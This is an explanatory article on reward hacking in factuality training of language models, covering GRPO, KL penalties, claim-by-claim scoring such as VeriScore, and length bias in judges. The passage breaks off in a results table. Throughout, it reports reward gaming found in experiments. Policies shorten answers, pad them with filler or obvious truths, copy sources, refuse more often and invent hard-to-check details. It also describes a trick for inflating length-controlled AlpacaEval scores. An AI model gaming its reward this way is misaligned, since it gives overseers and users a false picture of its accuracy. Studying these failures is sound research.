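# Reward hacking through length and style in factuality training of language models, and discrete rewards as a remedy

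## How is a language model trained with a factuality score?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities that depend on the preceding text. Its answers are fluent but mix accurate statements with invented dates, titles and family ties. These inventions are called hallucinations. One way to reduce them is to train the model further with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring system gives each answer a number, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the score measures factuality, the model should become more accurate.

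A model can raise its factuality score without improving what the score was meant to measure, by writing less or by padding its answers with safe general truths. This is called *reward hacking*, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) lists response length and style among the usual shortcuts. As a remedy, several research groups have since proposed replacing the finely graded score with a *discrete reward*, which has only a few possible values, in the extreme case just 0 and 1. Whether this helps depends on how training uses scores to change the model.

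### From scores to an update

The model being trained is called the *policy*. It defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The *reward* is the number that the scoring system gives an answer. In one training step, the policy generates several answers to the same prompt, the scoring system scores each one, and an optimiser slightly adjusts the model's weights to make higher-reward answers more probable and lower-reward answers less probable. The updated policy then answers the next prompt.

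"Better" needs a baseline. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict what reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, does without that network and compares each answer with its siblings. The *advantage* of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

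Suppose the policy writes four biographies of the same person, each with 25 checkable statements, and the reward is the share of statements that are correct. The biographies have 21, 18, 17 and 14 correct statements, so their rewards are 0.84, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.56. The mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.10, so the advantages are +1.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. The update makes the first two biographies more likely and the other two less likely.

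Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so training reinforces the four false statements in the best biography as strongly as its 21 true ones. The difference emerges only over many groups, because answers with a given falsehood score slightly lower on average than answers without it. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This is common with a right-or-wrong reward. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that roughly half the mathematics problems in each training batch dropped out because the sampled answers were all right or all wrong.

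Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how far apart the rewards are. If the four rewards had been 0.714, 0.702, 0.698 and 0.686, a tenth as far apart, the advantages would still be +1.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object that this gives extra weight to questions whose answers get nearly the same reward. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division, so the original group would have advantages of +0.14, +0.02, −0.02 and −0.14. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the drawback is that hard questions with one success among many failures then count for less, and those may be the ones worth learning from.

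Dr. GRPO also removes a second division, by the number of tokens in the answer. Under standard GRPO, a bad answer of 100 tokens with an advantage of −1.4 receives a push of −0.014 per token, while an equally bad answer of 400 tokens receives −0.0035. Long bad answers are therefore discouraged less per token than short ones, and short good answers are reinforced more per token than long ones. This can change the length of answers even when the reward does not depend on length, so a change in length after training does not by itself prove that the reward caused it.

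### The KL penalty

Left alone, this loop moves the policy towards whatever scores highest. The usual objective therefore subtracts a cost for moving:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy π writes to it, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, and E is an average over prompts and answers. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model would almost never write. The weight β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

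The exact solution to this objective is an ideal policy that gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts its comparison of training methods from this solution. If the starting model was equally likely to write the best and the worst of the four biographies, with rewards 0.84 and 0.56, the ideal policy writes the better one about twice as often at β = 0.4 and about 1,100 times as often at β = 0.04. A real run stops short of this ideal, but the formula shows the danger, because a gain of 0.28 has the same effect whether it comes from accuracy or from a flaw in the scoring.

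Flaws in the reward become more likely as training moves the policy away from the starting model. A learned reward model is usually trained on answers from the starting model or a similar one, and its scores are most reliable on answers like those. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the problem as distribution shift, in which the policy ends up writing answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a matching result, that the reward after training departs further from the ideal as the error in the proxy reward grows and as the KL penalty weakens. In factuality training, the penalty is also meant to preserve skills that the factuality score does not measure, such as coding and following instructions.

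### Why long answers have no exact checker

Some tasks mostly avoid this problem because a fixed rule can check the answer. For mathematics problems, Lanchantin and colleagues used Math-Verify, a program that recognises 1/2, 2/4 and 0.5 as the same number. They gave a reward of 1 if the answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise, and left out problems that ask for a proof, which answer-matching cannot check. Computer code can be run against tests. Such rules stay accurate when the policy drifts, so Liu and colleagues remove the KL penalty by setting β to zero.

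A short factual question with a known answer comes close to this case, but a request for a biography does not. The answer may contain dozens of statements, each true or false on its own, and nobody has a complete list of the true statements it could have included. People can check such an answer, but the work is slow and expensive. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers about $4 per answer to compare biographies with Wikipedia, statement by statement. At that rate, a modest training run with 4,000 prompts and four answers to each would cost about $64,000. So the reward has to come from an automatic process, which can also make mistakes. Researchers have used three kinds.

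### Scoring the answer as a whole

The simplest method is to have another model score the entire answer. An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to grade an answer, say from 0 to 10, or to pick the better of two. A model's *win rate* is the share of such pairwise comparisons that it wins. A *reward model* also scores answers, but it is specially trained on pairs in which people, or another model, have marked the preferred answer. Training adjusts the scores r₁ and r₂ of two answers so that the probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 equals exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). An answer that scores one point higher is then preferred about 73% of the time.

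Both take little compute and work for any prompt. But a judge that checks facts from memory can hallucinate too, so *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) rejects a judge as the sole reward for long answers. Judges also tend to favour long and polished answers.

### Scoring claim by claim

The alternative is to check each claim in the answer separately. FActScore, by Min and colleagues, splits a biography into short statements that each carry one piece of information and computes the percentage that Wikipedia supports. When humans did the checking, the ChatGPT of the time scored 58%. In 2024, Wei and colleagues extended the idea to other subjects with SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). *HalluLens* (2025), a later benchmark paper, describes SAFE as pairing a language model with Google Search. Song, Kim and Iyyer introduced VeriScore later, also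 in 2024, and most of the training work on long answers now builds on it.

VeriScore proceeds in four steps:

1. **Extract.** A language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence, with some surrounding text for context, and lists the *claims*: statements about events or states that evidence could settle. It skips advice, opinion and fiction, which the earlier methods often counted.
2. **Retrieve.** Each claim becomes a web search query, and the system collects up to ten results.
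3. **Verify.** A language model, the *verifier*, compares the claim with those results. The claim "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" counts as *supported* only if the evidence backs the founder, the year and the place.
4. **Divide.** If T is the number of claims and F the number of supported ones, *factual precision* is F/T.

F on its own is the *detail level*. The best of the four biographies above has a precision of 0.84 and a detail level of 21. An answer consisting of one correct claim has a precision of 1 and a detail level of 1, so precision alone would rank it higher. Song and colleagues guard against this by combining precision with a measure of recall, which is F divided by K and capped at 1, where K is the median number of claims across models' answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues consider K semi-arbitrary and report F directly. *Only Say What You Know* (2026)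 still uses the full pipeline, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

The *hallucination rate* of a long answer is the share of its claims that the check counts as incorrect, or one minus precision. When Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with search results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted fewer than 3%, and were inconclusive for the rest. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported", so most of the claims it marks down are ones that the search did not settle, and some of those are true. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tested the labels against two human annotators on 300 claims. VeriScore matched the annotators' consensus on 84% of them. Among the claims on which the annotators had agreed from the start, it was correct on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those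 it rejected. A reward based on VeriScore will therefore often penalize true but obscure claims.

For short questions, the hallucination rate is the share of answers that are incorrect. An *abstention*, a response such as "I don't know", does not count as incorrect. A model that gets 40 out of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 30 has a hallucination rate of 30%. If it learns to abstain on every question, the rate falls to zero.

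### A single verdict

The third kind of score also uses retrieved evidence but does not count claims. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) retrieve documents related to the prompt and the answer, then have a verifier check the whole answer against them. The reward is 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. They call this Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, or Binary RAR. All four biographies in the example would probably earn 0. An inconclusive claim does not lower the reward, whereas VeriScore counts it as a failure.

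Reaching one verdict per answer is also faster than reaching 25, which matters because every answer in training needs a score. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. Before they could train with it, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had to rebuild it to run in parallel, which cut the time to under five seconds. Binary RAR's developers report that it processes answers two to four times as fast as claim-by-claim scoring.

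### Offline and online training

Two minutes per answer was tolerable in earlier factuality work, which was mostly *offline*. In offline training, researchers collect answers once, score them, and pair better answers with worse ones. An algorithm such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and nobody scores what the model writes afterwards. In *online* training, the loop described earlier, the policy keeps writing new answers and the scoring system rewards them.

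Online training usually works better than offline training. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and raised its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 47.4% to 53.7% with offline DPO and to about 58% with online methods. Refreshing the answers only every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing them at every step.

Online training is also more likely to find and exploit errors in the reward. Suppose one answer in a thousand happens to use a trick that the scoring system overrates. In offline training, the trick matters only if it appears in the fixed pairs. In online training, the answer gets a high advantage, so the trick becomes slightly more common in the next round, where it is overrated again, and the error compounds. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw this when they moved an existing factuality score from offline to online use. The policy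 found several ways to raise the score, including giving less detail and straying from the question.

Offline training does not avoid these problems. The same team had to restrict its DPO pairs to answers within about 10% of each other in length, because the more factual answer tends to be shorter and DPO would otherwise learn to write shorter answers. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) summarises experiments by Tang and colleagues (2024), who found that both online and offline training can move a policy far from its starting point with no gain or even a loss in quality, and that offline methods deteriorated more. A plausible reason is that offline training doesn't sample from the policy as it drifts, so it can't correct what the policy has begun to write. Amatya and colleagues compared two offline and three online factuality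 methods on one base model and found that the choice between them mattered less than the choice of reward, although the training runs were smaller than the methods' original ones.

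## Why do judges of whole answers reward length and polish?

A single score for a whole answer has to cover accuracy, relevance, clarity and completeness, and length is easier to see than any of them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the people who compare answers. Long answers are hard to evaluate, so raters tend to take length as a sign of thoroughness, and the longer answer wins somewhat more often in the preference data. A reward model trained on those data learns the pattern, and an LLM judge can acquire a similar one from its own training. Training then pushes the policy toward longer answers, because it can raise its reward by lengthening any answer but can improve accuracy only where it has learned the relevant facts.

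GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so even a tiny preference for length can produce large advantages. If the policy generates four equally accurate answers of 100, 150, 200 and 250 tokens, and the reward model adds 0.01 for every 50 tokens, the advantages range from −1.34 for the shortest to +1.34 for the longest.

### Early evidence from preference training

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured these steps in *A Long Way to Go* on three preference datasets: WebGPT (human comparisons of long answers to questions), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (synthetic conversations). For each dataset, they trained a reward model and then used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model against it. They used language models to compare each trained model's outputs with those of the starting model.

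| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and learned reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that length does not explain | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
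| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The WebGPT data lean only slightly towards longer answers, yet the learned reward correlates closely with length. Judging by the training records, this may be because the reward model had little preference between the answers in most pairs, but usually favoured the longer one when it was confident. Most of its confident mistakes also favoured the longer answer.

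Singhal and colleagues separated the effect of length from other effects by sorting answers into 20-token bands and comparing rewards within each band. On WebGPT, almost none of the reward gain from training remained within bands. That estimate rests on few comparable answers, because training had moved most of them into longer bands. But with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, still only 15% of the gain remained.

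Singhal and colleagues also trained policies on a reward of 1 − |length/L − 1|, which peaks at a target length L and ignores content. These policies won about as often as those trained on the learned reward. The graders may themselves favour length, so the win rates alone prove little. But the length-trained policies also beat a baseline that sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT, their answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the baseline's averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Training on length must therefore have changed the content too. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive. Wang and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that models pad their answers with repeated statements and empty phrases, which is more than its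 main results establish.

### Length-controlled evaluation

The same bias affected the tests that researchers used to compare finished models. In AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark, a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) used the ordinary answers of one version of GPT-4 as the baseline, which has a win rate of 50% by definition. The same model's win rate was 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

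Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of the same length. They fit a regression to the judge's past verdicts:

P(model wins) = logistic(model quality + φ · tanh(d/s) + instruction difficulty)

Here d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict for that model. The tanh function flattens out, so a very large difference counts for little more than a large one. After fitting, the correction sets the length term to zero and averages the resulting predictions. For example, if the quality and difficulty terms add up to 0 and the length term is 0.6, the predicted win rate is 65% before the correction and 50% after it.

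With the correction, the same change of prompt moved GPT-4's score only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The evidence for that improvement is suggestive (p = 0.07), and agreement with voters does not measure factuality. Dubois and colleagues note that people on the internet may respond to surface features.

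The correction also introduced a new way to cheat. If a developer cuts weak answers down to a few characters, the regression attributes their losses to their length and adjusts the win rate upward. This raised one win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ reduced it to 12.2%.

### Judges and reward models in 2026

More recent judges no longer all prefer longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested several on pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. A Llama judge and two others favoured the longer version, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44, where zero means no preference. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and a Claude judge slightly favoured the shorter version at −0.12. When the shorter answer was a truncated version of a complete one, all the judges usually chose the complete answer, with accuracies of 0.88 to 1.00. A preference for length is therefore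 sometimes correct, which makes it hard to remove without also losing correct judgements.

Some reward models favour concise answers instead. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models could pick the correct solution to grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, a standard dataset, when one solution was concise and the other verbose. An older model, based on DeBERTa, chose correctly 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. Four newer models did better when the correct solution was concise. One of them, from AllenAI, chose correctly 81.2% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. A policy trained on such a model might gain reward by writing shorter answers.

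Training with a strong judge can still lengthen answers considerably. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a GPT-5 judge with other rewards for training on mathematics, code, translation and conversation. In their own system, a language-model agent picks a scoring tool for each query. If no existing tool fits, the agent looks online for a suitable reward model or writes a program that checks the answer. The system tests the new tool before adding it to its library.

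Feng and colleagues report that policies trained with the GPT-5 judge wrote answers about 30% longer than policies trained partly on rule-based checks. The gap was larger for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Its average answer length was 1,064 before training, 1,462 with the GPT-5 judge, 986 with RLAR and 693 with hand-designed rewards. Training with the GPT-5 judge also produced the highest conversation score, 78.3 against 74.8 for RLAR, but GPT-5 graded that test too, so the difference may partly reflect its bias. However, training with a smaller judge, Skywork-Critic, shortened the average answer to 692.

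Formatting caused a more severe failure. The prompts asked for a row of hash signs before the final answer to GSM8K problems and a LaTeX box around the answer in another mathematics dataset. When Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with any of three conventional reward models, it put every answer in a box. The automatic checker found no GSM8K answers in the required place, so accuracy there fell from 32% to 0. On the dataset that called for boxes, accuracy rose, in one case from 19.8% to 72.6%. The GSM8K drop therefore reflects wrong formatting more than poor arithmetic, but it shows that a reward model can fail to enforce an explicit instruction throughout training. Training with the GPT-5 judge avoided this failure and raised GSM8K accuracy to 92%.

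### Why detail passes for quality

A judge can check a mathematical solution by working through it, but it often has no comparable way to check a factual claim. Suppose it compares two biographies of a little-known chemist. One says that she was born in Graz in 1931, and the other says that her date and place of birth are uncertain. Without retrieved documents, the judge can check the first statement only against what it memorised in training, which may include nothing about her. It then has to rely on how specific, fluent and consistent the answer is. An invented year looks just like a correct one, so both get the same score, and both usually score higher than an admission of uncertainty.

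A judge that catches some falsehoods may still leave an incentive to invent details. If a specific detail gains 0.5 points when it passes and loses 2 when the judge recognises it as false, inventing details raises the average score as long as the judge catches fewer than a fifth of them. The policy can also learn to invent details mainly on topics where neither the judge nor most readers would notice, because a false date loses points in the life of Einstein but not in the life of the chemist.

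Wang and colleagues describe the same problem in chains of reasoning. An evaluator that assesses only the surface of an argument gives a fabricated derivation the same score as a genuine one, and the policy learns to produce whichever is easier. The evidence about judges is more direct. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which GPT-4 favoured long answers even when they were wrong. Chen, Asai and colleagues later found that the hallucination rate of Qwen3-8B rose during training with a judge reward.

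### Taking length out of the reward

The crudest remedy is a maximum length, and it fails if the reward doesn't distinguish finished outputs from truncated ones. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that rewrites search queries for a large short-video platform. Generation stopped at 30 tokens and a relevance model scored the output so far, so a rewrite cut off at the limit could earn the same reward as one that ended naturally. The policy also learned to add clauses covering several possible meanings of a query, because the relevance model gave slightly higher scores for overlapping words. Reward kept rising while more and more rewrites hit the limit.

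Wen and colleagues responded by multiplying the reward by min(25/length, 1)^0.05, and by a further 0.98 if the limit cut the rewrite off. A rewrite stopped at 30 tokens loses only about 3% of its reward. In a comparison on one week of data, the penalty reduced the share of rewrites that hit the limit from 82% to 38% and the average length from 27.6 to 22.9 tokens. The reward measures rose slightly.

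Length penalties have worked less well for open-ended answers. Singhal and colleagues tried one on their three datasets. On WebGPT and Stack, training with the penalty did not raise the reward. On RLCD, answers became shorter, but the graders preferred them to answers from ordinary PPO only 44% of the time.

A length penalty can also make a model less accurate and more confident. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted up to 8 reward points per 100 tokens. At the strongest setting, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. The same training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence at the level of the starting model, so the penalty caused the change.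 Lamparth and colleagues note that hedging takes words and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so cutting caveats both reduces the length penalty and raises the reward model's score. They tested only one small policy with one reward model, but factuality training is meant to prevent this kind of side effect.

Another approach is to match lengths in the training data. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one. This worked well on Stack, where answers shrank to 148 tokens and the graders preferred them to those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. But on WebGPT the reward model's accuracy dropped to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, and on RLCD the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. AdapAlpaca, a variant of AlpacaEval, matches lengths at evaluation time instead. Answers of equal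 length can still differ in polish and confidence, and developers cannot learn from an equal-length comparison whether a longer answer would have been worth the extra reading.

Other methods try to separate length from quality in the reward model. Some train it to predict the two separately, and others estimate the effect of length on its scores after training and subtract it. In *One Bias After Another*, subtraction raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on verbose correct solutions from 56.2% to 75.5% without lowering its accuracy on concise ones. The DeBERTa model fell below 50% on both kinds of solution, which suggests that its scores depended on little besides length.

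Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published correction of this kind on five reward models. Across AlpacaEval as a whole, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But training compares answers to the same prompt, and there the correction went too far. All four of the strongest reward models now gave higher scores to shorter answers, and in three of them the new bias was larger than the original. When the researchers used the corrected scores to choose the best of several sampled answers, length-controlled win rates fell in two cases and rose in two others.

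Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. The same corrected reward can succeed with one starting model and fail with another because the two models write different answers. The effect is visible only in what a model writes when trained with the corrected reward. They therefore recommend trying a correction on at least two starting models and measuring accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) in the resulting answers. They reviewed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out a shifted bias.

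## How can a claim-by-claim score rise without a better answer?

Claim-by-claim scoring removes some of the incentives that judges of whole answers create. An empty phrase earns nothing because it contains no claim, and an invented date lowers the score unless the verifier happens to find support for it. But a policy can still raise its factual precision without correcting any errors. It can leave out claims it might get wrong, state general truths, add correct facts the user did not ask for, or repeat a fact that is probably true.

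Suppose a user asks about Marta Heller, an obscure chemist invented for this example, and the policy writes four answers. The first is a full biography in which most details are wrong. The second gives five correct facts about her. The third gives the same five facts and adds 15 correct statements about chemistry in general. The fourth says only that she was a chemist. The 15 statements about chemistry are what Amatya and colleagues call *filler claims*, true statements that do not address the prompt.

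| Answer | Supported (F) | Total (T) | F/T | F/(T+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full biography, mostly wrong | 9 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Five relevant facts | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Five relevant facts and 15 filler claims | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| One fact | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Most readers would prefer the second answer, but plain precision, F/T, is the same for the second, third and fourth. The last column shows the version that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used for training, which adds 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. With this version, the answer with five relevant facts scores well above the answer with a single fact, but the padded answer scores higher than both.

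Under F/(T+1), adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the probability that the verifier will accept it is higher than the current score, and removing a claim raises it whenever that probability is lower. For the full biography, at 0.29, adding a guess with a 40% chance of being right raises the expected score. For an answer at 0.80, the same guess lowers it, while a textbook statement with a 99% chance still raises it. As the policy becomes more accurate, it therefore gains by dropping specific claims about obscure subjects and adding safe generalities.

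### Saying less

Longer answers tend to be less precise even before anyone trains on the score. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), the precision of a model's biographies was about 94.5% when the researchers asked for 100 words, 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at around 500. Precision fell less for descriptions of other subjects, from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. On the biography figures, a policy could gain four points just by shortening its answers from 500 words to 100. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its own training runs often produced overly brief or uninformative answers, and that there was a trade-off between the number of claims and their accuracy.

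The shortening can go much further when the model has sources to copy from. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied retrieval-augmented answers, in which the model receives source passages with the question. Their reward was the share of an answer's sentences that a checking model found supported by those passages, so it measured agreement with the sources, not truth in general. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO, first on this reward alone and then with either a KL penalty or a penalty for copying. The results below are for ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers.

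| | Before training | Reward alone | With KL penalty | With copy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported sentences (the reward) | 87.1% | 98.9% | 92.3% | 92.0% |
| Average words | 74 | 14 | 60 | 37 |
| Text copied from the passages | 38.8% | 72.8% | 39.2% | 11.8% |
| Empty sentences | 21.5% | 18.1% | 28.5% | 67.4% |
| Refusals | 6.1% | 0.0% | 14.7% | 64.5% |
| Exact match with reference answers | 45.5% | 27.6% | 41.8% | 20.2% |

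A passage almost certainly supports a sentence copied from it. Before training, the sentences the model wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied. Training on the reward alone therefore led to very short, mostly copied answers that had a nearly perfect score but contained less of what the questions asked for.

The KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but answers still became shorter and refusals more than doubled. The copy penalty reduced copying, but the model then declined most questions and wrote more empty sentences. Pham and colleagues define a sentence as empty if the checker accepts it when given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. A model that answers from memory has no passages to copy, but it can still shorten its answers, refuse, or state the obvious.

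*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collapse with a stricter reward, which was 1 if a judge found every sentence supported and 0 otherwise. In early runs with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open reasoning model, answers became much shorter within a few training steps. The researchers then added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge, but this did not remove the incentive to write short answers. In the final comparison, the share of fully supported answers rose from 20.6% to 51.2%, while the average number of factual sentences fell from 19.4 to 8.6.

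### Stating the obvious and repeating it

A policy can also keep its answers long and fill them with obvious facts. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core: Robust Factual Precision with Informative Sub-Claim Identification*, point out that an answer repeating "Biden is a human" ten times could have perfect precision. Their less extreme example describes Adil Rami as a professional football player, then as part of a football squad, then as a player in a football league. Each sentence adds a supported claim but almost no new information.

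To measure the effect, they fine-tuned two models to write deliberately bad biographies in two styles. One style stated things that are true of nearly any subject, and the other repeated easy facts in different words. Ordinary biographies from Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model, had a FActScore of 54.0%. The same model scored 83.0% when fine-tuned to make obvious statements and 78.0% when fine-tuned to repeat facts. GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, scored 82.2% with obvious statements but only 35.4% with repetition, probably because it had to produce a true fact before it could repeat one, while "she was a person" requires no information about the subject.

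The gains were smaller where ordinary answers already scored well. On geographic topics, Mistral scored 79.9% with ordinary answers, 86.7% with obvious statements and 84.9% with repetition. This fits the threshold rule above, because a near-certain claim raises the score less when it is already high.

Adding easy truths can also offset errors in the score. Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, made each supported claim false with a probability of one half, and then appended obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough added sentences, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals. If an answer has 10 supported claims out of 20, making five of them false halves its precision from 0.5 to 0.25. Adding 11 obvious truths then raises it to 16 out of 31, or 0.52, without correcting any of the false claims.

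These models learned to write such text from examples, so the experiments show that the score rewards it, but not that reinforcement learning would discover it. Older, mostly anecdotal evidence suggests that it can. In *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023) developed MARIO, a method for training small models to explain their answers. In a side experiment, they rewarded a model of 0.7 billion parameters for factual explanations. Their preferred fact-checking tool needed a web request for every score and was too slow for repeated rounds of training. They instead scored each explanation by the probability that a larger language model would answer "yes" when asked whether the explanation was factually correct.

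The model that Ramnath and colleagues trained began to repeat itself. Asked whether a snow leopard can swim, it wrote "The snow leopard is a cat" twice. They then added a reward for varied wording, and the explanations became incomplete. Asked whether someone on Venus would be unlikely to suffer from hypothermia, the model defined hypothermia but didn't mention the temperature on Venus. They give examples but no frequencies, and they saw similar repetition in a larger model that they had only prompted, so the original reward may have strengthened an existing tendency. That reward scored whole explanations, but checking each claim doesn't solve the problem by itself. According to Amatya and colleagues, VeriScore gives credit for supported claims even when they are repeated or irrelevant.

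### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Filler claims are harder to rule out than short answers, because an answer full of them can be accurate, detailed and free of repetition. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues encountered this in early experiments with VeriScore as a reward. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", their model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and offered to explain immigration law. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and a high detail level, but contained only one fact about Wildes. They note that, in the extreme case, a model could answer every question with the same accurate encyclopedia article.

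Their remedy, in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, is a reward with three parts:

R = F/(T+1) + λ · log(1+F) + μ · W

The first part is the smoothed precision from the table of four answers. The second rewards detail, but the logarithm gives diminishing returns, so going from 5 to 10 supported claims adds about five times as much as going from 40 to 45. In the third, W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model and 0 if it does not. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance. An output that does not follow the required format of reasoning followed by an answer receives −1 instead.

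The starting model acts as the judge. It writes its own answer to the question, then decides whether that answer or the policy's is better. The judge is instructed to ignore length and not to check facts, since the first part of the reward already checks them. Using the starting model avoids running another model to write the reference answers. It also means the relevance term measures only whether the policy has stayed at least as helpful as it was before training.

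A reward with all three parts can still fail to rank the best of the four answers about Marta Heller first. Suppose the judge prefers only the second answer, the one with five relevant facts, to the starting model's reply. With λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, that answer earns 0.83 + 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.95, while the padded answer earns 0.95 + 0.03 + 0 = 0.98. With λ = 0.1 the gap widens, to 1.26 against 1.11, because the detail term counts filler claims the same as relevant ones. To reverse the order, the relevance bonus would have to exceed 0.13 with λ = 0.01 and 0.24 with λ = 0.1.

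The bonus has more influence on answers that contain errors. In an answer with 40 claims, it raises the score about as much as turning four unsupported claims into supported ones. Whether that is enough to keep a policy on the subject depends on how many points of precision it can gain by drifting, and finding that out takes an experiment.

### What each part of the reward did

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,000 factual questions, which a larger model, Llama 4, wrote to resemble those of real users. They used 3,000 of the questions for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The original model wrote ten answers to each of these questions, reasoning before each answer to recall facts and leave out uncertain ones. The most precise answer became the training example. They then used the other 4,000 questions for reinforcement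 learning with Dr. GRPO, in which the model wrote four answers to each question. The reward covered only the final answer, not the facts in the reasoning.

The models answered six sets of prompts. LongFact calls for detailed accounts of particular objects or concepts, Biography calls for biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, and FAVA and AlpacaFact contain more varied factual questions. Factory-Hard and FactBench-Hard contain prompts that language models tend to answer inaccurately. VeriScore measured precision and the numbers of supported and unsupported claims, and GPT-4o compared each answer with one from the starting model. The figures below are averages over the six sets.

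| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
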